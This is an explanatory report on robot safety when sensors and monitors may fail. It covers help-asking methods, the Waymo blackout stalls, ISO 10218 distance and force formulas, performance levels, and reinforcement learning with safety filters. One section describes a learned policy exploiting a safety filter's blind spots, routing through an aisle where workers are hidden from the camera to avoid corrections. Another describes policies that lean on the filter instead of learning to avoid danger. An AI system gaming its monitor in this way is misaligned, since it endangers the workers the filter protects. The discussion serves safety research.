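Asking for help is useful when the robot can't choose among several actions but a person can. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The robot keeps every option whose score is above a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

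Suppose a worker says "hand me the bracket" and there are two on the tray, one steel and one aluminium. If the model scores the steel one 0.5 and the aluminium one 0.4, and the threshold is 0.2, the arm asks which one she wants. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, it hands over the steel one.

Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction from 400 example tasks with known answers. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. This gives 99% confidence that the examples are representative enough for the robot to complete at least a chosen share of new tasks, such as 95%. The method needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives they tested.

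The guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the examples and on people always answering correctly. If the robot asks for help on 40% of its tasks and people answer one question in 20 incorrectly, the permitted failure rate rises from 5% to 7%. *LBAP* (2024) uses KnowNo as a baseline and adds an estimate of whether each proposed step is feasible. Derner's method, described earlier, also weighs how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone against how serious a mistake would be.

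A robot arm can wait for an answer to a question about brackets, but a hazard may require action sooner. If a worker takes ten seconds to answer, the arm has to make about 150 decisions in the meantime, so it needs somewhere safe to wait. Self-driving cars do too. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not.

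### When many robots ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

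Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the regulator. For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and staff retrieved them after the rest.

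*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that some of the stopped cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the company's hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

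It was still a failure of the fallback. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but it depends on having enough people to answer, and a power failure makes many cars ask at once. A factory could have the same problem. Suppose one supervisor answers questions from 40 arms and takes a minute over each. If each arm works for an hour on average between questions, she is busy about two-thirds of the time and most waits are short. If steam on the lenses makes the arms ask every 20 minutes, she can keep only 20 working at a time. The other 20 wait, which adds little safety if the answer is nearly always "go ahead".

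Adding supervisors would help, and so would handling the queue better. Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so if requests are answered in the order they arrive, a car that has had its answer can still be stuck behind one that is waiting for an answer. He also points out that the wireless link may go down in a power failure.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The cars can then act less cautiously because they have separate information about the outage, not just because they have waited a long time. A supervisor could similarly confirm once that steam is the cause, then move all the arms to routes that avoid it.

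### Restarting

The Cruise car restarted because it misread the crash. The conditions for restarting a robot should depend on why it stopped. If a worker walked in front of the arm and there is no reason to doubt the detector, the arm can continue once she has left. If the detector is in doubt, someone has to clean or repair it, or the arm needs an independent release of the kind described earlier. If the arm may have hit someone, a person should inspect the gripper and the space around it before any release.

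When every robot in a fleet shares a fault, the operator needs to repair the fault as well as release the robots. Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had written an update that would have kept the car stationary in the October crash, and promised to install it before resuming driverless operation. After the blackout, Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

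Sinha and colleagues' method never returns the robot to normal operation after an alarm. This makes its guarantee simpler, but every false alarm ends the job. The Simplex architecture does return control to the task policy, so the robot may switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. Suppose the arm stops whenever its risk reading exceeds 5% and restarts whenever it falls below that. If the reading hovers around 5%, the arm could start and stop several times a second.

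Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for restarting. Suppose the reading varies randomly around 5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the errors are independent from one check to the next. With a restart threshold of 3% and 15 checks a second, noise alone would release the arm about once every 35 minutes. Requiring the reading to stay below 3% for two seconds would make an accidental release practically impossible. Real errors often persist from one image to the next, so engineers should use recorded readings to choose the waiting time.

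A lower threshold doesn't help if the arm keeps returning to the same problem. It might back away from the coat hook, get a low reading, drive forward, and detect the coat again. Cao and Bansal's simulated arm had a related difficulty, because its task policy had to resume from positions missing from its training data. When the handover arm restarts, it should discard its old commands and plan again from a familiar posture. It should also count its stops. After a second stop at the same hook, it could try another route, and after a third, put the bracket on a nearby shelf, park out of the aisle and call someone.

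## What do robot safety standards require when sensing may fail?

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, limits how factories can set thresholds and fallbacks. It requires designers to allow for delay and measurement error when they decide how close a moving robot may come to a person. It also allows a robot to work without detecting people at all if its contacts are too gentle to injure them. The standard limits how often safety equipment may fail, but it offers much less protection against a person detector that isn't broken and still fails to detect someone.

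### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published the current edition in February 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with grippers, sensors and other machinery. The previous edition, from 2011, named four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave no details. From 2016, integrators got the details from a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, which contained formulas for safe distances and limits on contact forces.

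*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and traces how Part 2 absorbed that document. The distance formulas are now in a binding annex. The contact limits are in an annex that is formally only informative, but the main text refers to it, so integrators can hardly ignore it.

ISO (2025) explains in the introduction that only a whole application can be collaborative, because the danger also depends on the task, so Part 2 doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". A small, hot metal bolt, for example, can do more harm than a large box of tissues. The maker of the handover arm therefore can't declare it safe for handovers in general, and the integrator has to assess it with these brackets at these stations.

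According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed both parts of the standard as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Authorities now presume that a manufacturer who follows them meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

Part 2 applies to a mobile arm's reaching and gripping but not to its driving, because ISO (2025) excludes hazards that come from the mobility of a platform carrying a robot. The United States has a separate series for industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the last part, on the duties of companies that use these robots, appeared in September.

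### How far away must a moving robot stay?

In speed and separation monitoring, the safety monitor compares the distance between robot and person with a required minimum. If the distance is too short, the robot slows down or stops. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the minimum from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms:

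$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Suppose a worker walks towards the handover arm at 1.6 metres per second while the gripper moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, braking at a constant rate. The last three figures in the table are assumed allowances.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
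| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's travel while it brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.08 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.06 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Required distance | 1.05 m |

Most of the required distance allows for movement before the arm stops, so an unnoticed delay can leave the arm too close to the worker. If the camera images are 0.1 seconds older than the designers assumed, the worker and the gripper together cover another 0.26 metres, and the arm should have kept 1.31 metres away. An arm that starts to react at a measured 1.05 metres would still be moving at about 0.2 metres per second when it touched her, even if every position measurement were exact. The delay of two-thirds of a second that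 Cao and Bansal introduced in their hardware test would add 1.7 metres to the required distance.

The sum has hardly changed in the new edition. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the formulas from ISO/TS 15066 into Annex L of Part 2 and made them binding. ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safeguards, uses a similar sum. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives the 2024 version as

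$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z,$$

where K is the speed of approach, T the total time to stop, D_DS an allowance for reaching past the sensor and Z a supplement for other errors. The contents list that ISO (2024) published for this edition includes a clause on speed and separation control.

The intrusion allowance also comes from ISO 13855. For sensors that use light beams, Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the allowance in millimetres as 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor can detect. The 8 centimetres in the example correspond to an object 24 millimetres across. A sensor that only detects objects of 40 millimetres or more would need an allowance of about 21 centimetres.

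The walking speed is also an assumption. If the worker ran at 3 metres per second, the arm would need a distance of 1.61 metres. Some researchers assume a speed lower than the usual 1.6 metres per second. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 because the workspace is small. With the paper's other figures and steady braking, the distance is about 35 centimetres at that speed, compared with 53 centimetres at 1.6 metres per second.

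### What the rule does to a handover

A robot can also turn the rule round and compute how fast it may move at its present distance d from the person. With reaction time T, braking deceleration a, assumed human speed v_h and total allowance A, the limit is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(d - A)} - aT - v_h.$$

Bricher and Müller explain that a system which can't measure the person's speed has to assume 1.6 metres per second beyond half a metre and 2.0 at closer range. For the handover arm this gives:

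| Distance to the worker | Highest speed towards her |
|---|---|
| 1.05 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.70 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.43 m/s |
| 0.36 m or less | 0 |

The arm therefore can't bring a bracket to a worker's hand under this rule, but it can hold the bracket out and stay still while she reaches for it.

ISO/TS 15066 also allows a robot to use the person's measured speed. If the camera shows that the worker is standing still, the formula permits 0.87 metres per second at a distance of 36 centimetres. The arm can then deliver the part much sooner, but its safety depends on the camera measuring her speed correctly as well as her position, and on her not stepping forward during the third of a second the arm takes to stop.

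Designers have a strong incentive to rely on such measurements. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm repeating a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements came from a recording. Under the standard speed limit, the arm completed 41 laps at an average of 15% of its planned speed. It completed 994 laps with a barrier-function filter that used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm would get while the arm was stopping.

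The second robot could also leave its path to move around the person, so better prediction doesn't explain the whole difference. Its deviations were large, and a swerving arm could hit a fixture or confuse the worker, so Parma and colleagues developed a second controller to limit the deviations. If no permitted movement satisfies the distance constraint, that controller brakes as hard as the motors allow.

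### From a laser scanner to a learned detector

Most installations measure the distance with simpler equipment. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors two fields in a horizontal plane. When someone enters the outer field, the robot slows in proportion to how close she is to the inner one, and it stops when she reaches the inner field.

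Such a scanner stops the arm for any object that returns its beam, including a coat or a passing cart, so it doesn't have to distinguish a worker from other objects. To avoid needless stops, Himmelsbach and colleagues propose adding thermal cameras, which could detect an operator up to 4 metres away in their tests, so that the robot can keep a shorter distance from machines than from people. This would save time but add a new risk, because the robot would keep only the shorter distance from a worker whom the cameras classified as a machine. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that clothes weaken the heat signal.

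Bricher and Müller applied the formula to learned person detectors. They used a colour camera with a depth sensor and compared four types of neural network. To measure the delay, they had the robot's controller flash a light bulb and timed how long the system took to register the flash, process the image and slow the robot. The worst delays alone accounted for up to about 1.4 metres of the required distance. To measure position error, they compared the networks' estimates with markers on a person's body. Within 4 metres of the camera, the depth error was at most about 10 to 15 centimetres, but at 6 metres it could exceed half a metre.

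The best detector still cut the time for a screwdriving task by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task, ten times with each method, and call their system "not a certified or deployable safety system".

Their error allowance is also less cautious than it may appear. They built it from average errors and standard deviations. If errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six will exceed the average by more than one standard deviation.

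A larger allowance for position error could correct that. But one of the four types, the network that draws a box around each person, failed to detect people at all when they were in certain poses. A larger allowance doesn't help then, because the formula has no estimated position to apply it to and permits full speed.

### Limiting the force of a contact

Power and force limiting protects people the robot hasn't detected. The integrator limits the robot's speed and force so that a collision stays below the limit set for each part of the body. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 body regions in the annex, which keeps the values from ISO/TS 15066.

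The limits depend on the type of contact. In a transient contact, the robot bumps a body part that can move away. In a quasi-static contact, it traps the body part against something, such as a hand against a bench, and the limits are stricter. Force and pressure have separate limits, and IBF Solutions notes that pressure matters most for sharp edges. The same push hurts more on a smaller area, so a push within the force limit might still exceed the pressure limit if the arm makes contact with the edge of a bracket instead of a padded gripper.

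*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The calculation treats the body region as a spring with stiffness k. A force F compresses the spring until it stores an energy of F²/2k. In the collision, the available energy is ½μv², where v is the speed of the robot relative to the person and

$$\mu = \frac{m_r\, m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

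combines the effective masses of the robot and the body region. Setting the two energies equal gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Suppose the force limit is 150 newtons and the arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, or 15 when it carries a 5-kilogram housing. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the chest has 40 kilograms and 25 newtons per millimetre. (These are round figures for illustration and not the standard's limits.)

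| Contact | Empty gripper | With the housing |
|---|---|---|
| Hand that can move away | 0.73 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Chest | 0.34 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a bench | 0.17 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

The housing makes almost no difference to a free hand, which is light and moves away, but it matters for the chest and for a trapped hand, which absorb more of the energy. The last row is too generous even for these figures, because it uses the same force limit as the others and assumes that the motors stop pushing on impact.

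If the arm could trap a hand anywhere in the factory, it would have to move at less than 0.2 metres per second, compared with 1 metre per second in the earlier example. In Bricher and Müller's experiment, a robot without any sensor for people had to move at the lowest permitted speed all the time. Detecting people and slowing down only near them cut the task time by up to 35%. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that distance monitoring or ordinary fencing will often remain the better choice for fast work.

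Bricher and Müller's robot combines the two methods. It moves fast when nobody is close and slows to a speed that meets the contact limits when someone approaches. This is efficient, but it loses the main advantage of force limiting, because the robot can hit a worker at full speed if the detector misses her. For the handover arm, a collision with someone's chest at 1 metre per second would have about nine times the permitted energy. The contact limits protect an undetected person only if they apply all the time, or at least everywhere a person could be undetected.

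Force limiting doesn't prevent every injury. A hot housing can burn someone at any speed, and a heavy one can fall on a foot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face, and that integrators must now measure contact forces and pressures. The edition also lists ways to make contact less harmful, such as rounding edges and adding soft surfaces.

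### Performance levels

Both methods depend on equipment that can break. A scanner may lose power, or a faulty controller may fail to limit the robot's speed. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, therefore grades each safety function from a to e by how often it may fail dangerously, so that it can no longer protect someone. Level d allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million.

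Suppose a factory has 40 handover arms, each running 6,000 hours a year. If their protective stops only just meet level d, the factory can expect one dangerous failure about every four years. At the better end of the range, it can expect one about every 42 years. The stop may well fail when nobody is near the arm.

Engineers reach the required level by using reliable parts and self-tests that detect faults early. They can also use two channels, so that if one fails the other can still stop the robot, provided that no single cause disables both. According to IBF Solutions, the old edition required level d and a two-channel arrangement, called category 3, for nearly every safety function. The new edition sets a default level for each function, such as level d for a protective stop, which a sensor triggers, and level c for an emergency stop, which a person triggers. Designers can depart from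 these defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Level b is enough for them, because they can do little harm even if a safety function fails. The handover arm moves at four times the Class I speed limit, so it belongs to Class II and needs level d.

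The new ISO 10218 no longer makes Category 3 mandatory. In an interview in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the robot-control supplier's staff explain that a design without it can qualify if its rate of dangerous failures per hour is low enough, and they ask whether single-channel safety systems will follow. A single channel could meet that limit, but the robot would have one less source to compare when deciding whether its monitor is wrong.

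### A detector that works as built

The performance level covers random faults, and the standards address design errors through rules for specification, review and testing. For example, Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition requires checksums for safety settings. A checksum can show that nobody has changed the 1.05 metres in the arm's controller, but not whether that distance is enough.

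A learned detector can pass all of these checks and still miss a worker. Suppose the computer has no fault, the program works as intended, and a checksum confirms that the network is the one the programmers tested. The network can still give a low score to a person crouching beside a rack because its training data included few such images. The two cars that failed to brake for clothing with reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests probably had no broken parts either, since both could brake for plain black clothing.

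A second channel that runs the same network on the same image can reveal a damaged memory chip, but if the network itself fails to detect a worker, both channels will miss that worker.

If missed people count as failures, the numbers are very different. Suppose each arm has ten encounters with workers an hour, and the detector misses the worker in one of every 10,000. That is a good result for a learned detector, but it means one miss per arm every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the highest rate that level d allows. The factory's 40 arms would have 240 misses a year. Most would do no harm, since the worker might be out of reach or the detector might find her in the next image.

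Bricher and Müller suggest using the share of failed detections to estimate the quantities that performance levels are based on, such as the average time to a dangerous failure. But these misses don't occur at random. A worn relay fails at an unpredictable time regardless of who is nearby, while a detector that can't recognise people sitting with outstretched arms may fail almost every time someone sits that way. Its hourly failure rate therefore depends on the furniture and the workers' habits, and it can change suddenly when the factory buys new overalls.

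A scanner has blind spots too, as the earlier example of dark overalls shows. But its makers can fully describe its task, which is to detect any object of a given size and reflectivity within a given range. They can then test it with the object that is hardest to detect within those limits. Nobody has a similar description of every way a person can look to a camera.

### Standards for sensors and AI in safety functions

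One approach is to certify better sensors. According to Parma and colleagues, a 2022 specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, led to certified systems on the market that track people in real time. In their experiments, a camera with a learned body tracker located the person, and a combined radar and camera sensor provided a second check.

IEC TS 62998, whose first part dates from 2019, addresses doubtful readings more directly. It covers sensors and combinations of sensors that protect people, and has them report confidence information along with their measurements. A safety controller can then slow the robot when fog or dirt makes a measurement less reliable, although the confidence information can itself be miscalibrated. For the handover arm, this would formalise the lens checks and sensor comparisons described earlier.

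ISO and its electrical counterpart IEC have also begun to address AI in safety functions in general. Their technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) distinguishes using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. The handover arm's person detector is an example of the first. An ordinary laser scanner that can stop the arm regardless of what action the arm's learned task policy outputs would be an example of the second, and existing standards already cover most of the requirements for such a scanner.

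TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't set requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a series of technical specifications. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as a guide for professionals who develop safety-related systems and lists the same three uses of AI. The ISO/IEC comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

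The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Sipes (2026) reports in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* that the updated requirements formally include AI and cybersecurity. For some safety components that use machine learning, manufacturers will need an outside body to assess the product instead of declaring its conformity themselves.

The Regulation applies this rule to components with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. That term clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the factory. It fits less well if the makers train the detector and then freeze it before delivery, although both kinds can miss the same worker. An outside assessor will also need a measure of how good a detector has to be, which ISO 10218 doesn't provide. ISO 10218 was recently listed as a harmonised standard, but under the old Directive.

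### Robots that must balance

The standards above mostly assume that a robot is safe once it has stopped and its power is off. A humanoid without power may fall on someone, so Agility gave Digit 5 the option of sitting down. Sipes reports that the lack of safety rules and technical standards is one of the most often cited barriers to using humanoids on a large scale, and that users currently bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls.

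ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for such machines. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still had several stages to go before publication. The draft covers only the robots themselves, in workplaces closed to the public. A planned second part will cover integrating them into applications.

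Research hasn't filled this gap in the standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology. The missing rules matter for a balancing robot even when no person detector is involved, because the robot can't simply cut its power when its sensors may be wrong.

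## Can a robot be trained to doubt its monitor well?

ISO 10218 doesn't specify how a robot should act when its monitor is in working order but probably wrong. In the methods described so far, engineers write a rule for this case by hand, for example by setting a limit on how far UNISafe's predictors may disagree. A robot might instead learn the rule from experience.

Training should make the robot's caution depend on how reliable its monitor is at the moment. Suppose the handover arm's monitor gives a risk reading of 0.05% twice, once with a clean lens and once with steam on it. The arm should move normally the first time and slow down the second time, then speed up again when the steam clears. Training has failed if the arm always moves slowly or always acts on the reading.

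As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work on a robot trained end to end to doubt its safety monitor well. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) comes fairly close. Its robot learns to plug in a USB connector while a network estimates the risk of each proposed action and how much evidence supports that estimate. A recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or the evidence too thin. In their tests, this reduced unsafe events by 13.4–57.1% compared with earlier methods that use a recovery policy. But Shithil and Liu set the limits for risk and evidence from recorded data, and the task policy's reward does not depend on doubt. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026), "self-doubt" concerns whether the learning process is stable, not whether a safety monitor is right.

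### A simulated car with a faulty view

The closest experiment is a driving simulation in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze et al., 2025). A car had to drive 150 metres as fast as possible behind two others that kept braking. It saw a simplified view of the road from above and could only accelerate or brake. The researchers trained one driving policy on correct views and two more on views with other cars deleted, changing the deletions every 50 to 400 time steps. One of the latter two also received a signal that identified the missing cars.

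| | Correct views | Faulty views, no signal | Faulty views, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished, changing faults | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Runs finished, no faults | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Share of actions that were braking, changing faults | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Distance to the car ahead, changing faults | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |

The policy with the signal adjusted to it, staying about 24 metres behind the car ahead when the view was correct and 29 or 30 metres behind when one or both of the cars in front were missing from it. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the signal generally helps the car finish faster while accounting for risk. But the policy with the signal finished fewer runs than the one without it in all five test conditions. Its runs were shorter on average, perhaps partly because a crash ends a run.

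The reward may explain this, because the penalty for a collision was 50 points, the same as for running out of time, while each metre of progress earned 3 to 5 points. A factory would set a far higher penalty for collisions. The signal also always identified the fault correctly, which a real robot could not expect. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn to use information about its own perception, but it provides no evidence that the car became safer.

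### Learning the filter along with the policy

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train the safety filter as well as the task policy. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, first fits an ensemble of seven networks to the data collected so far. It then trains a filter entirely on runs predicted by the ensemble and, like UNISafe, counts too much disagreement between the networks as a failure. With this filter on, it trains the task policy and collects new data. The new data make the predictions reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can permit more.

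In each state the filter outputs a vector u with a length between 0 and 1. This gives a direction w = u/‖u‖ and a limit b, and the filter permits an action a only if

$$w \cdot a \ge b, \qquad b = (2\lVert u \rVert - 1)\,\lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. Take a cart that a motor can push left or right with a force between −1 and 1. If u is 0.25, then b is −0.5, and the filter permits three-quarters of the possible forces. If u is 0.75, then b is 0.5, and it permits only a quarter. A longer u therefore means a stricter filter.

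The filter gets 1 point for each step in the safe and reliable region and loses 100 for leaving it. Training also subtracts a penalty proportional to the length of u. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty on the cart task, the filter still worked but became too strict, and the task policy received less reward.

Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs on each. In one, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged figure had to walk without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each training run on the cart task. The three baselines had at least a hundred times as many failures as Dyna-SAuR on both tasks, although the paper shows their counts only on a logarithmic plot. One baseline limits the expected number of failures, one learns a filter by interacting with a simulator, and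 one has no safety mechanism. The baseline with no safety mechanism earned the most reward on both tasks. Dyna-SAuR earned the second most on the cart task and roughly tied for second on the walking task.

These counts exclude the data Dyna-SAuR needs before it starts. The researchers collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking figure, all without safety constraints. At the handover arm's 15 decisions a second, 4 million steps would take 74 hours, so engineers would have to collect them in simulation or well away from people.

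Dyna-SAuR meets part of the target, because it is very cautious where it has little evidence and becomes less so as evidence arrives. In checks on the cart task, predictions were accurate everywhere the method classed them as reliable and in a considerable area beyond, so it was more cautious than it needed to be. But this caution applies only to predictions of motion. The program always received the cart's exact position, so there was no detector that could fail. The method also relies on disagreement between networks, which gave no warning of the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's driving test.

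### What a perfect filter guarantees

Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter, φ, already exists and overrides exactly those actions that could make a failure unavoidable. They also assume that every run starts in a state from which the robot can stay safe, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the rewards and the behaviour of the surroundings don't change over time.

They then prove that the robot never fails during training, whatever the task policy proposes, and that learning algorithms which converge without a filter also converge with one. The result given earlier, that a perfect filter costs a safe robot no reward in the long run, depends on a simple observation. The policy can propose anything, but the robot carries out only safe actions, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best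 safe action:

$$\max_{a} \left\{ r(s, \phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\} = \max_{a\ \text{safe}} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}.$$

Here r is the reward, and V(s′) is what the robot can still earn from the next state. Both problems lead to the same equation, which has only one solution.

The proof assumes a perfect filter, so the robot has no reason to doubt its monitor. An imperfect filter might block some safe actions, which may reduce the policy's reward, or pass some dangerous ones, which the maximum on the left would then include. The proof also assumes that the filter doesn't change, which is false if a lens gets dirtier during a shift.

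Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car with two tasks. One relied on a learned safety value and let some violations through, though two methods without a filter had more. The other, a rollout monitor, allowed no violations in any of five training runs per task. With either filter, the car earned at least as much reward as with the unfiltered methods. But the rollout monitor had an accurate simulator, and a stationary car was known to be safe. No simulator predicts people as accurately, so the handover arm's results would probably be closer to those of the first filter.

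### A policy that leans on its filter

If a filter corrects every dangerous proposal, the task policy may never learn to avoid making them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to cross paths among obstacles with a filter switched on, then removed it. The table gives the share of runs with a collision after the removal:

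| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from the actions carried out | 8.0% | 100% |
| The same, plus imitating the filter in near-collisions | 0% | 7% |

Suppose the handover arm's policy proposes to drive the gripper into a worker's hand, and the filter stops the arm instead. Standard training pairs the dangerous proposal with the harmless result, so it can rate the proposal too highly. Training on the stop the arm carried out, rather than on the proposal, avoids this error. But the filter also keeps near-collisions out of the data, so the policy gets no practice handling them. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generated artificial near-collisions and trained the policy to copy what the filter would do in them.

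There is also a proof that small errors in copying don't accumulate, at least for robots that control their speed directly. If a robot never approaches an obstacle more than ν faster than the filter would allow, it enters the safety margin by at most ν/α, where α sets how quickly the filter lets the distance shrink. With ν at 0.1 metres per second and α at 2 per second, the limit is 5 centimetres.

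The handover arm would still use its filter in the factory, but when the detector misses a worker, the filter doesn't intervene and the arm carries out whatever the task policy proposes. An unreliable fallback causes a similar problem. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery policy for a simulated four-legged robot completed its task only 70–91% of the time. Methods that relied on it kept re-entering unsafe states and never learned to avoid them.

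Designers can also discourage this reliance through the reward. Eisele and colleagues subtract the size of each correction from the reward, so the task policy gets more reward if it needs fewer corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) adds a training loss that reduces the mismatch between the policy and its filter.

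### A policy that exploits blind spots

Penalizing corrections can strengthen the policy's incentive to go where the filter misses hazards. Suppose the arm can reach a station by two aisles. In the first aisle, the detector finds every worker and the filter often slows the arm. In the second, racks hide workers from the camera, so the filter rarely intervenes. If the reward counts only deliveries and corrections, the policy will learn to use the second aisle. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward so that it doesn't compete with performance. This is reasonable when the filter is good, but it gives the policy no reason to avoid places where the filter fails.

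*Turning Safety into Competence* trains the task policy with the same filter the robot will use later, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. But a policy trained this way can also adapt to the filter's errors.

Direct evidence of such exploitation is scarce. Oh and colleagues' learned filter let violations through, but the counts don't show whether the policy had learned to seek out the gaps. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trained simulated cars to cope with random errors in their observations, then trained a second program to choose the errors. The cars' reward fell steadily as this program learned, which is indirect evidence that learning can find weaknesses that random testing misses. The second program was trying to cause trouble, though, whereas a task policy would only be looking for reward.

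### A policy that learns to stop

The evidence for excessive caution is stronger. When Grabowsky and colleagues deleted all other cars from the view, the policy without the signal braked 95% of the time. It covered 46 of the 150 metres and used nearly all of the 7,500 time steps allowed. During training, a road that looked empty had often contained hidden cars, and the policy had no way to tell when it was really empty.

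Gadipudi and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier method that penalises a robot for approaching any safety limit. With three robots and four obstacles, every route approached some limit. The penalty kept the robots from reaching more than about 12% of their goals, and they still collided in 5–67% of runs.

### A training procedure from published parts

The following procedure is a synthesis. Most of its parts come from published work, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

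Engineers would keep the arm's task policy and filter fixed and train a small additional policy to adjust the arm's caution. This policy outputs a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the highest speed the filter permits. The factor can only slow the arm, so it follows the one-way rule. *CAPABLE* (2026) similarly keeps a robot's main policy fixed and lets a second, learned policy compensate for joint faults by changing each arm command by at most a tenth of its maximum.

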